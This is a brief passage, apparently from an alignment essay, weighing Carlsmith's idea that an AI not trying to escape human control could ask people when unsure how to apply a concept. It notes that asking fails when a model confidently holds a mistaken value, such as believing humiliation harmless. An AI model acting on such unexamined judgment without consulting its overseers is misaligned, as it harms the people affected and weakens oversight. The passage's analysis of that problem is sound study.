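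Carlsmith suggests that an AI that isn't trying to escape human control could often ask people when it is unsure how to apply a concept. Asking would help in the tutor case if the model recognised the case as difficult, but not in the assembly case, because a model that firmly believes humiliation is harmless would not be unsure and so would not ask.
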